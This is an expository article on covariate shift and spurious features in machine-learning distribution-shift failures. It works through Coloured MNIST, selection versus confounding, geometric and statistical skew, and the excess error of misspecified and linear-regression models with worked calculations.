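# Covariate Shift and Spurious Features in Distribution-Shift Failures

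## What are covariate shift and spurious features?

Covariate shift and reliance on spurious features are two reasons a machine-learning model can do well on data like its training data but badly on other data. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same, and the model may be inaccurate on inputs that have become common. A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. A model that relies on it fails when the correlation weakens or reverses. The two problems often occur together, and many authors treat them as one, but either can occur alone.

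In supervised learning a model receives an input x, such as a photograph or an email, and predicts a label y. The *source distribution* is the distribution the training data come from, and the *target distribution* is the one on which people use the model. Each is a joint distribution over inputs and labels, and each splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The factor p(x) describes which inputs occur and how often, while p(y|x) is the distribution of the label given the whole input. If x is a coloured image, for example, p(y|x) conditions on shape and colour together, not on either alone.

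Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), chooses the model f with the lowest average loss on n source examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. This average does not depend on the target distribution. How much that matters depends partly on the *support* of each distribution, the set of inputs that have positive probability under it. If a hospital starts to admit more elderly patients, the frequency of each kind of patient may change while the support stays the same. A textbook chapter, *Environment and Distribution Shift*, gives a harsher case, in which a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to sort cartoons of them, almost none of which lie in the source support. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor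 to work outside the support of its training data.

### Which part of the distribution changed

*Dataset shift* is the general term for a difference between the source and target joint distributions. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) used it in the title of the field's first book on the subject, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. *Covariate shift* is the special case in which p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable). The book's opening chapter, by Amos Storkey, illustrates it with a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not the risk for a person with given habits.

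*Conditional shift*, often called concept shift, is a change in p(y|x). After a housing boom, a flat of the same size on the same street sells for more, so an older model that predicts price from size and street predicts prices that are too low, even if the mix of sizes and streets on sale has not changed.

*Label shift*, or prior probability shift, is a change in the label frequencies p(y) while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays fixed. Storkey's example is a spam filter when the share of spam changes but the characteristics of spam and wanted mail do not. Label shift also changes p(y|x). Suppose a word appears in 20% of spam and 5% of wanted mail. If half of all mail is spam, an email with that word is spam with probability 0.8. If a tenth of all mail is spam, the probability falls to about 0.31.

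On one influential view, the direction of causation determines whether a problem can have covariate shift or label shift. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) confines covariate shift to problems in which the input determines the label, such as credit-card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. It confines label shift to problems in which the label produces the input, such as diagnosis, where a disease produces symptoms. The rationale is that a change in how often a cause occurs leaves the mechanism from cause to effect intact.

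Some assumption of this kind is necessary when the target data have no labels. Unlabelled inputs determine only the target's p(x), which many joint distributions share. Tasche (2023) therefore calls estimating class frequencies in the target an ill-posed problem unless one restricts the candidate distributions, typically by assuming covariate shift or label shift, neither of which can be established from the inputs alone.

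Papers use these terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected definitions of covariate shift and found that Cieslak and Chawla had defined it as a change in p(y|x), the reverse of the usual meaning. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition but calls it "individual selection bias", whereas Storkey reserves "sample selection bias" for data collection that depends on the label. The paper by Moreno-Torres and colleagues also contains an error, because one of its illustrations presents as covariate shift a case in which the best possible boundary between two classes moves. If p(y|x) stays the same, so do the best prediction at every x and the best boundary, and a change in p(x) can only alter how often each error occurs.

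They also reserve "concept shift" for cases where one factor changes and the other stays the same. They say that cases where both p(x) and p(y|x) change are rarer, and they considered them impossible to solve. Both change in the best-known test case for spurious features.

### What the model relied on

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce the subject with the example of classifying cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by relying on the background. It then fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) attributes such correlations mostly to selection bias in how people gathered the data.

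One way to expose the problem is to separate data by the conditions under which it was collected. An *environment* is one of the resulting datasets, all of which are for the same task. If 80% of the cows in photographs from one country stand on grass, and 90% in those from another, the link between grass and cows is strong in both countries but differs between them. An *invariant feature* has the same relation to the label in every environment considered.

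Arjovsky and colleagues make this precise with a linear example. A variable X₁ has variance σ², the label Y is X₁ plus independent noise of variance σ², and a second variable X₂ is Y plus independent noise of variance 1. Regressing Y on X₁ gives a slope of 1 for any σ². Regressing Y on X₂ gives a slope of σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 in an environment with σ² = 10 and 0.976 in one with σ² = 20. Only X₁ is invariant, but X₂ is by far the more accurate predictor in both environments, and least squares with both variables gives X₂ a weight above 0.9. If a later environment sets X₂ to a million regardless of Y, the predictions become absurdly large.

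A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned position and ignored shape, so it classified new pictures with the same layout very well but fell to chance when the layout changed. They also describe a pneumonia classifier for chest X-rays that could identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals, the classifier predicted pneumonia reasonably well, but it did worse on scans from new hospitals.

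Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, the word means non-causal, so the correlation arises by chance or because a third variable drives both variables. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 machine-learning papers on the topic and found only 12 that used a causal definition. The other reasons given for calling a correlation spurious were that it does not generalise (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), is harmful (80), or is not one a human would use (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

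The definitions of "spurious" conflict in some real cases. Tides and moonlight rise and fall together because the phase of the moon drives both. Neither causes the other, so statisticians call the correlation spurious, but it is stable and a person could sensibly use one to predict the other, as Bell and Wang note. A common cause can be as stable as any mechanism, which is a problem for the argument in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) that spurious correlations often come from confounders (common causes) and are therefore affected by natural shifts. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that a spurious correlation be non-causal and also change in the test data.

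*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of images with controlled backgrounds, instead calls a correlated, non-causal feature spurious only if the classifier treats it as a feature of the class. This definition depends on the model's behaviour, so a feature that the model does not use cannot count as spurious under it.

A feature can also be called spurious because the designer did not intend the model to use it. The stars and moons could be told apart by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that which of these is the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Defining spurious features by instability also requires some judgment, because no correlation holds in every conceivable distribution and somebody has to choose which environments count. But after that choice, researchers can use data to test whether a relation holds across those environments,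 which makes instability the most workable criterion for questions about distribution shift.

### Coloured MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-class problem with a misleading colour. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so shape agrees with the final label 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each image red or green so that colour agrees with the final label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

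A rule that predicts from colour is therefore right 85% of the time on average in training but 10% of the time in the test, while a rule that predicts from shape is right 75% of the time in both. When shape and colour conflict, colour is right more often in both training environments, so the rule with the lowest training error always follows colour.

To see what has happened to p(y|x), let green be the colour that goes with label 1 in training. (The original pairs red with label 1; the arithmetic is the same.) Take a red image of a digit from 5 to 9, "shape 1" for short, and treat the two labels as equally common. In the environment with 90% agreement, an image with label 1 has shape 1 with probability 0.75 and is red with probability 0.1, which multiply to 0.075. For an image with label 0 the figures are 0.25 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.225. Bayes' rule then gives

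p(y = 1 | shape 1, red) = 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.225) = 0.25

In the test environment, red has probability 0.9 under label 1 and 0.1 under label 0, so the same calculation gives label 1 a probability of 0.675 / (0.675 + 0.025), or about 0.96. This is conditional shift, because an identical picture probably has label 0 in training and almost certainly has label 1 in the test.

| Environment | Colour rule correct | Shape rule correct | Probability of label 1 for a red image of shape 1 | Share of all images that are red with shape 1 |
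| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training, 90% agreement | 90% | 75% | 0.25 | 15% |
| Training, 80% agreement | 80% | 75% | 0.43 | 17.5% |
| Test | 10% | 75% | 0.96 | 35% |

The last column shows that p(x) changes as well, since the combination of red with shape 1 becomes about twice as common. Checking each feature separately would not reveal this change, because half the images are red and half have shape 1 in every environment. Since both p(x) and p(y|x) change, Coloured MNIST is among the cases that Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought impossible. It is tractable because shape keeps the same relation to the label in every environment (given shape 1 alone, the probability of label 1 is always 0.75). The gap between 90% and 80% in the training data indicates that colour's relation to the label varies.

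In the experiment, an ERM network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. The most any rule could score on fresh training images was 85%, so the network had presumably memorised some of the flipped labels. Its test score suggests that it gave shape a little weight. A network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on greyscale versions of the images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test.

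The greyscale network's accuracy hardly changed under the same conditional shift in the coloured images and their labels, because the network could not use colour, the feature whose relation to the label had changed. The kind of shift describes how two datasets differ, so one cannot infer from it which features a model used.

Covariate shift can also make a model fail without any spurious feature. For example, a model might learn to predict a car's braking distance from its speed, using training data from city streets. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, but a straight line fits well enough over the narrow range of city speeds. On a motorway, with the same car on the same kind of surface, the line predicts distances that are much too short. The relation between speed and braking distance is the same as in the city, so this is covariate shift. Speed is the model's only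 input and is relevant to braking distance, so the failure isn't due to a spurious feature.

Covariate shift and spurious features have different remedies, but the two problems can overlap. The classical correction for a change in p(x) is importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by p_target(x)/p_source(x). Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant for spurious features. It seeks a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment, and it reached 66.9% in the Coloured MNIST test. But Geirhos and colleagues list "learning under covariate shift" among the older names for work on shortcuts, with some justification. A researcher can also tie colour to label by selecting which images enter the training set, and the shortcut can then fail while p(y|x) stays the same, so it is not always clear which remedy applies.

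## Can a shortcut break while the labelling rule stays the same?

A shortcut can break while the labelling rule stays the same, as a small change to Coloured MNIST shows. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) left out the random label flips, so that the digit alone determines the label. They coloured each digit red or green at random, then kept only some of the pictures. In one training environment, they kept a picture with probability 0.9 if its colour agreed with its label (green for 1, red for 0) and with probability 0.1 otherwise. These probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2 in the other training environment, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the test environment. Among the pictures they kept, colour therefore agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, as in the original Coloured MNIST.

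A red seven has label 1 in all three environments, so p(y\|x) never changes. Only the frequency of red sevens changes, which makes this covariate shift. A model that predicts from colour still fails in the test environment as badly as it does on the original. The table assumes the two labels are equally common before selection.

| Environment | Probability of label 1 for a green picture | Probability of label 1 for a red digit from 5 to 9 | Share of pictures that are red digits from 5 to 9 |
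| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training, 90% agreement | 0.9 | 1 | 5% |
| Training, 80% agreement | 0.8 | 1 | 10% |
| Test | 0.1 | 1 | 45% |

Selecting data by label normally changes p(y\|x), but not here, because the digit fixes the label and so selecting on colour and label amounts to selecting on the picture. If Ahuja and colleagues had first flipped a quarter of the labels and then selected on agreement between colour and the resulting label, a red seven in the 90% environment would have label 1 with probability 0.25, by the same arithmetic as in the original Coloured MNIST. Colour carries information about the label that shape lacks in the original dataset, but not in theirs.

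### What changed and what the model uses

Since covariate shift is a property of two datasets and a shortcut is a property of a model, all four combinations occur:

| | Model relies on a spurious feature | Model relies on no spurious feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only p(x) changes | Colour rule on the digits that Ahuja and colleagues selected | Straight-line model of braking distance, moved from city to motorway |
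| p(y\|x) changes | Colour rule on the original Coloured MNIST | Model of flat prices from size and street, after a housing boom |

The last case is debatable. A strict reader could call size spurious because its relation to price has changed. But size and street are the model's only inputs, and dropping either would not have helped it predict the new prices.

### How one feature's relation to the label can change alone

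Let z be one feature of the input, such as colour. The distribution of the label given z alone is an average over all the inputs that share that value of z:

p(y\|z) = Σₓ p(y\|x) p(x\|z)

Covariate shift leaves p(y\|x) unchanged but can change p(x\|z), the mix of inputs that share a value of the feature z. This can change p(y\|z), which is the average of p(y\|x) over that mix. In the selected digits, 90% of the green pictures in one training environment show a digit from 5 to 9, compared with 10% in the test environment, so p(y\|green) changes. The shift does not change p(y\|shape), because every picture of a seven, for example, has the same label whatever its colour.

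The two conditional distributions are easy to confuse, partly because some authors classify shifts by p(y\|z). *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (Hu, Sang and colleagues, 2021) uses "conditional distribution shift" for a change in the distribution of the label given an irrelevant feature. The study trained networks to classify gender in CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, with hair colour as the irrelevant feature, and to classify MNIST digits in four colours, with colour as the irrelevant feature. When the link between the irrelevant feature and the label changed, mean accuracy fell from 99.1% to 28.3% over six networks on CelebA, and from 97.6% to 0.3% over five networks on the digits. The 0.3% is so far below chance that the networks must have been relying on colour. In a setting where colour carried no information about the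 digit, several of the networks scored about 98% on data like their training data, so shape nearly determines the label. In this report's terms, the drop on digits therefore happened under something close to pure covariate shift.

### Selection, confounding and features that the label causes

Whether p(y\|x) changes when a spurious correlation breaks depends on how the correlation arose. Ahuja and colleagues use a linear model in which the label is Y = γX₁ + ε, where X₁ represents shape and ε is noise independent of X₁. A second feature X₂, such as the background, can correlate with Y for several reasons.

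Under *selection*, data collection depends on X₁ and X₂. The background then correlates with shape, and through shape with the label, but it is independent of ε. Given X₁, the background adds no information about the label, so γX₁ is the best prediction in every environment.

Under *confounding*, an unmeasured cause affects both the background and the label, which the model expresses as X₂ = ε + N, with N as further noise. A feature is *anticausal* if the label causes it, as a disease causes a symptom, and then X₂ = Y + N. Either way, X₂ carries information about ε that X₁ lacks, so the best prediction uses it. If ε and N are independent and Gaussian with variances σ² and s², the best predictions are

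confounding: γX₁ + wX₂

anticausal feature: γX₁ + w(X₂ − γX₁)

where w = σ²/(σ² + s²). If s² differs between environments, so does w, and p(y\|x) changes.

If σ² = 0, however, w is zero for any positive s², and even an anticausal feature produces only covariate shift. The kind of shift therefore depends on label noise as well as the direction of causation, whereas Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat the direction as sufficient. If the digits had noise-free labels, painting them according to those labels, with the right error rates, would give the same data as selecting them.

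Ahuja and colleagues argue that the original Coloured MNIST, in which the label determines the colour, is a poor model of many real datasets. When people label photographs, the picture exists before the label, so the label cannot have caused anything in it, and selection is a more plausible source of spurious correlation. Ahuja and colleagues also prove that ERM reaches the best predictor under covariate shift if it has enough data, every environment has full support and the model class contains the right function. In their linear model with confounding or anticausal features, however, ERM continues to use X₂ no matter how much data it has.

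In their confounded version of Coloured MNIST, they flip a quarter of the labels and use colour to record, with some error, whether they flipped each one. In training, green usually means "flipped". If the two groups of digits are equally common, half the green pictures have label 1 in every environment, so colour alone has no correlation with the label. Combined with shape, colour is highly informative. A green seven has label 1 with probability 0.25 in one training environment and 0.96 in the test environment. So p(y\|x) changes while p(y\|colour) stays the same, which is the reverse of the pattern in the selected digits.

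### Why the support matters

If p(y\|x) is stable, a model that had learned it at every input would not need a shortcut. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a theorem about representations. A representation T(x) is *sufficient* if it keeps everything in x that helps to predict the label, so that p(y\|T(x), x) = p(y\|T(x)). It is *minimal* if one can compute it from any other sufficient representation, so it keeps nothing else.

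They compare the source distribution with an "ideal" one, in which every combination of label and spurious attribute is equally common, so that cows appear in deserts as often as on grass. The robust features are the minimal sufficient representation T_ideal under the ideal distribution. A representation T′ contains spurious features if T_ideal does not fully determine it under that distribution, meaning the conditional entropy H_ideal(T′\|T_ideal) is above zero.

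Theorem 1 concerns T_source, the minimal sufficient representation under the source distribution. If the source and the ideal distribution differ only by covariate shift, then

H_source(T_source \| T_ideal) = 0

So, on source data, the robust features determine everything in T_source. For classification, this is because a minimal sufficient representation is equivalent to the list of label probabilities p(y\|x), which covariate shift does not change at any input in the source support.

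The subscript on H matters because the equation holds only on source data. By Corollary 1, if the source and the ideal distribution have equal support, T_source is also minimal and sufficient under the ideal distribution. This can fail when the source has smaller support. Suppose every cow in the source stands on grass and every camel on sand. Background alone is then a minimal sufficient representation, and the animal's shape determines the background, as the theorem requires. Under the ideal distribution, shape does not predict background, and a model that kept only background would be right half the time.

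A small support can also keep a model from learning a robust feature. For example, a detector that has to distinguish smoke, gas and clean air may learn nothing about gas if the source data contain no leaks.

In the selected digits, every combination of colour and digit class occurs in every environment, so shape is the minimal sufficient representation on the distribution as a whole. If Ahuja and colleagues had discarded all, rather than most, of the pictures whose colour didn't match their digit class, colour and shape would have predicted the source labels equally well, and no amount of source data could have shown which one to use.

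Zhou and colleagues consider equal support unrealistic because real datasets are limited. Their result also describes the best representation for a distribution, which a network may not learn from a finite sample. A representation that keeps both shape and colour is also sufficient, and ordinary training does not make the network discard colour.

### Why networks use colour when shape is enough

In the original Coloured MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so using colour improves a network's training accuracy. This explanation fails when the labels are noise-free, because shape then predicts them perfectly. Another common explanation is *simplicity bias*, networks' tendency to prefer features that are simpler to learn, but its usual models assume that the spurious feature also predicts the label perfectly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021), in *Understanding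 the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for reasons that networks still use spurious features when neither explanation applies.

They defined a class of easy tasks in which the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly and has the same distribution in every environment. Within each label class, the spurious feature is independent of the invariant one. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, and the model receives the two features as separate inputs. Because the invariant feature determines the label, p(y\|x) never changes, so these are all cases of covariate shift.

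In the simplest such task, the label y is 1 or −1, the invariant feature x_inv equals y, and the spurious feature x_sp equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The *max-margin classifier* is the linear rule whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training point. Equivalently, it has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This requires w_inv + w_sp ≥ 1 for the majority, whose spurious feature agrees with the label, and w_inv − w_sp ≥ 1 for the minority. Any non-zero w_sp makes one of these conditions harder to meet, so the smallest weights have w_sp = 0, even if 99% of the examples belong to the majority.

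So the failure does not occur in the four-point version of the cow and camel problem. Nagarajan and colleagues give two reasons why it occurs with richer data.

#### Geometric skew

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they found that a max-margin classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples. They suspect that larger samples contain more hard cases. Let w_all be the smallest weights that classify the whole training set from the invariant feature alone, and w_min the smallest that classify only the minority. Since the minority is small, ‖w_min‖ is much smaller than ‖w_all‖, a gap they call *geometric skew*. It is then cheaper to let colour handle most of the majority and use shape mainly for the exceptions. With r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, their first theorem states, in its informal version,

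1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1

The weight on the spurious feature is at least 0.8 when r is 0.01 and at most about 0.11 when r is 0.9. When the weight is near 1, reversing the spurious feature lowers an example's score by about 2, which is enough to misclassify an example that scored 1.

They also tested the idea on medical survey data, using a linear classifier to predict obesity from habits, height, weight and similar features. On the original data, it made no test errors and gave almost no weight to whether a person used public transport. They then selected a training set in which that feature agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. A classifier trained on this set correctly labelled 99.5% of test cases where the feature and label agreed, and 57.2% where they disagreed. The original classifier's perfect score suggests that the features determine the label, so this is the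 same kind of shift as in the selected digits.

#### Statistical skew

Networks stop training after a finite time, usually before they reach a max-margin solution. In the four-point task, Nagarajan and colleagues solved the course of training exactly for the exponential loss, starting from zero weights and with very small steps. After training time t,

w_sp/w_inv = ln(A/B) / ln(AB)

where A = 1 + 2pt, and B is the same expression with 1 − p in place of p.

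At the start all examples have the same loss, so the first steps follow the average correlation and increase w_sp in proportion to 2p − 1. The gradients shrink as the model fits the data better, so later steps take a very long time to undo this increase. With p = 0.9, the ratio w_sp/w_inv starts at 0.8, falls to 0.17 at t = 1,000 and is still 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. This effect is called *statistical skew*. It alone does not cause errors in the four-point task, because w_inv is always larger than w_sp. But at t = 1,000, a spurious feature about six times as strong as in training would change the prediction, and in richer data, examples with a faint invariant feature are more vulnerable.

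"Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" separates statistical from geometric skew in neural networks by duplicating examples, which leaves the geometry of a dataset unchanged. The first training set contained two copies of each of 30,000 MNIST images, one with an added spurious channel that agreed with the label and one with a channel that disagreed. The second contained the same images plus enough duplicates for the agreeing copies to outnumber the disagreeing ones 10 to 1. The network trained on the second set was less robust when the spurious channel changed. A similar test on CIFAR-10 had the same result, although even the network trained on the balanced set was somewhat sensitive to the spurious feature. The paper suggests that other causes, specific to neural networks, may also be at work.

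### Coloured lines and tinted cats

Nagarajan and colleagues also added coloured lines to CIFAR-10 photographs, with one arrangement of colours for each class. In training, half the pictures had the arrangement that belonged to their class, and each of the rest had one of the other nine, chosen at random. A ResNet, a common type of image network, scored 84.6% on the training distribution and 72.5% on the test distribution, where the lines no longer matched the classes. The objects were as recognisable as before, apart from the few pixels under the lines.

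In their next experiment, colour and label were uncorrelated. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs either bluish or greenish, regardless of the animal, but made only about 20 of the 18,000 training pictures greenish. When every test picture was greenish, accuracy was 58%, at least 20 points lower than on the training distribution and not far above the 50% expected by chance. The drop was smaller when a tenth of the training pictures were greenish.

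They explain this with a spurious feature that nobody would notice by eye. Each picture spreads one greyscale image over the blue and green channels, in the ratio 95 to 5 if it is bluish and 5 to 95 if it is greenish. The two channels always add up to the original image, while blue minus green is that image multiplied by 0.9 in bluish pictures and by −0.9 in greenish ones. A rule that recognises cats from this difference works for almost all the training data but gives the opposite answer on greenish pictures.

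This fits the definition of a spurious feature, but it is also correct to say that the network had seen hardly any greenish pictures and was inaccurate on them. The spurious-feature explanation is more specific because it predicts the direction of the errors.

In a third experiment, they added a line to one channel of every CIFAR-10 picture, whatever its class, and made the line brighter at test time, as a camera fault might. Accuracy fell by at least 27 points, to 57.6%. The line was not a spurious feature, because it had no correlation with the class. They attribute the drop to a faint copy of the photograph in the same channel, which the network used and the brighter line disturbed. When they removed the copy and left only the line, brightening it did not reduce accuracy.

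Hu and colleagues found similar failures with new colours. Networks trained to classify gender on people with blond and black hair, in equal numbers for each gender, scored 97.9% on people with those hair colours and 87.8% on people with brown and grey hair. On digits in new colours, mean accuracy fell from 93.9% to 37.9%. They attribute these drops to a "marginal spurious correlation", but this is a loose use of "correlation" because hair colour did not predict gender in training. Covariate shift to inputs outside the source support is a better description.

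### Later tests of the explanation

Both skews depend on how gradient descent behaves with losses such as cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which keep falling as margins grow, even after the model classifies every example correctly. If this incentive to increase margins causes the reliance on shortcuts, removing it should reduce that reliance. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) supports this for a linear task with a perfectly predictive invariant feature. A shortcut gives majority examples larger margins than minority examples, so a loss that favours equal margins discourages using the shortcut. In that task, a classifier with uniform margins uses only the invariant feature, provided the model has no more parameters than it needs to fit the data.

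The proviso is serious for modern networks, which usually have far more. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that controlling the margin is not enough to prevent shortcut learning. It examines cross-entropy loss with an added penalty on the squared size of the output, and squared error, for which such a penalty does not move the decision boundary. Networks trained with squared error still learned shortcuts. The margin therefore explains part of the effect, and the paper attributes the rest to the process of fitting the labels.

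The skews also suggest balancing the groups in the data, so that no minority is left for the shortcut to fail on. This is not always enough, because *Spawrious* includes spurious correlations that reduce accuracy even when the classes are perfectly balanced across groups. Lynch, Kaddour and Silva, in *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, built a dataset without any spurious correlation they could conceive of between interpretable factors. Their classifiers still did worse on new distributions than on the training distribution. The difference between two colour channels is hardly an interpretable factor, so shortcuts like those in the cat and dog pictures could account for some of that gap. The brighter line suggests that some of the gap would remain even without these shortcuts.

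## Why does a model that uses no shortcut fail when its inputs change?

Under covariate shift, a model's average error can rise although its error at each particular input stays the same. Let e(x) be the expected loss of an already trained model at input x. It depends only on the model's prediction at x and on p(y|x), and neither changes. The average error is

on the source: Σₓ p_source(x) e(x)

on the target: Σₓ p_target(x) e(x)

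so the target error is higher only if inputs with a large e(x) have become more common.

Some inputs have a large e(x) for every model because their labels are noisy. If a hospital starts to admit more patients whose symptoms fit two diseases equally well, even the best possible diagnosis will be wrong more often. The *excess error* is the model's error minus the lowest error any predictor could achieve, so it leaves out the error caused by noisy labels.

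A model that uses no shortcut can have large excess error on the target because its model class is too simple or because the source data contain few or none of the inputs that are common in the target.

### The model class is too simple

Suppose x is 0, 1 or 2 and y = x² exactly. The straight line with the lowest mean squared error on the source distribution below is 1.63x − 0.21.

| x | y | Line's prediction | Squared error | Source probability | Target probability |
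| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −0.21 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.42 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The line's mean squared error is 0.189 on the source and 0.488 on the target. The input x = 2 accounts for about half of the source error and more than four fifths of the target error.

The only feature, x, determines the label by the same rule in both distributions, so there is no spurious feature to remove. A model without x could only predict a constant. The best constant on the source is 0.85, and its error on the target is 4.55. A quadratic model passes through all three points and has no error on either distribution.

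The line fails because of *misspecification*, meaning that its model class contains no function equal to the true relation. More source data would not help, because least squares approaches the line 1.63x − 0.21 as the data become unlimited. Least squares is maximum likelihood for Gaussian noise, and Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that in some misspecified problems, maximum likelihood never converges to the model in the class that is best for the target. Here, the best line for the target is steeper, and importance weighting can find it from source data.

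Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, give the general form for linear models. Let f(x) be the true average label at x, h(x) a list of chosen features such as (1, x), and θ their weights. The best weights for a given input distribution minimise the average of (f(x) − h(x)ᵀθ)² over that distribution. If some θ makes h(x)ᵀθ equal f(x) at every input, that θ is best for every input distribution. Otherwise, the best θ depends on which inputs are common. In the example above, adding x² to the features would make an exact fit possible, so the same θ would be best for every input distribution.

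Some of the theory excludes this problem by assumption. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025), for example, assumes that a single weight vector minimises both the source and the target error. The y = x² example violates that assumption even though p(y|x) never changes.

### The source data contain few of the relevant inputs

A richer model has more to estimate, which matters once the labels are noisy. Suppose each label is x² plus independent noise with variance σ². A quadratic can take any values at three points, so least squares sets its value at each point to the average of the labels there. With n source examples, about n·p_source(x) of them have input x, and their average has variance σ²/(n·p_source(x)). The excess error on the target is therefore about

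(σ²/n) × (0.10/0.45 + 0.45/0.45 + 0.45/0.10) ≈ 5.7σ²/n

Without any shift it would be 3σ²/n. Most of the increase comes from x = 2, which makes up almost half of the target but only a tenth of the source. With σ² = 1 and 100 examples, the quadratic's excess error is about 0.06, still far below the 0.49 of the straight line with unlimited data. But if x = 2 had a source probability of only 0.001, its term alone would be 450σ²/n, or 4.5 with the same variance and an n of 100. (With so few examples the sample would probably not contain x = 2 at all, so the formula is only a rough guide.)

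The same reasoning works for linear regression with any number of features. Let y = xᵀβ + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ², and let Σ = E[xxᵀ] be the matrix of second moments, which is the covariance matrix if the inputs have mean zero.

1. Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, start from the standard result that the least-squares estimate β̂ has mean β and covariance (σ²/n)Σ_source⁻¹, with Σ_source computed from the sample.
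2. At a target input x, the excess squared error is (xᵀ(β̂ − β))². Its average over the noise and the target inputs is the trace of Σ_target multiplied by the covariance of β̂.

When n is much larger than the number of features, the sample's second moments are close to the true ones, so

excess target error ≈ (σ²/n) · tr(Σ_source⁻¹ Σ_target)

If the two matrices have the same eigenvectors, the trace is the sum of tᵢ/sᵢ, where sᵢ and tᵢ are the source and target variances along the i-th direction. Without shift, every ratio is 1, and d features add dσ²/n to the expected error. A direction with source variance 0.01 and target variance 1 adds 100σ²/n, 100 times as much as it would without shift.

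For example, suppose a linear regression with two features is fitted to n = 1,000 source examples with noise variance σ² = 1. The first feature has variance 1 in both distributions, and the second has variance 0.01 in the source and 1 in the target. Because the second feature hardly varies in the source, its estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.32, compared with 0.03 for the first. The excess error is 0.002 on the source and 0.101 on the target. Reducing the excess error on the target to 0.002 would take about 50,500 source examples.

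A test on held-out source data would not reveal the problem. Typical source values of the second feature are about 0.1, so an error of 0.32 in the slope changes a typical prediction by only 0.03. On source data, every direction contributes σ²/n to the excess error, however little the inputs vary along it.

Ge and colleagues generalise the formula to many other well-specified models by replacing Σ with the Fisher information, which measures how much information the data contain about the parameters. They prove that maximum likelihood achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that, for large enough n, no algorithm can improve on the rate by more than a constant factor, even when given the target's exact input distribution.

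There is more room for improvement when data are scarce and one knows that β is not too large. Lei and colleagues derive an estimator for this case that shrinks β̂ most along directions in which the target inputs vary little, since errors there do little harm. If the two matrices have the same eigenvectors, its risk is the sum of

(σ²/n)(tᵢ/sᵢ)(1 − λ/√tᵢ)

over the directions where the last factor is positive. The constant λ is larger when the bound on β is tighter or the data are noisier. The estimator's worst-case risk is at most 1.25 times that of the best possible estimator. The ratio tᵢ/sᵢ is still there, however, and as the bound on β loosens, λ goes to zero and the risk returns to the sum of the ratios.

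#### Irrelevant directions

Inputs can also shift in a direction that has no effect on the label. Ge and colleagues analyse logistic regression with source inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d. The target inputs are spread over the same sphere, shifted by a distance r at right angles to the true weights. This shift changes no label probability, so a model with the true weights would be unaffected. But a fitted model gives the irrelevant direction a small weight by chance, and the trace in their formula grows in proportion to d + r². The shift has little effect while r² is below d, but accounts for most of the trace once r² is well above d.

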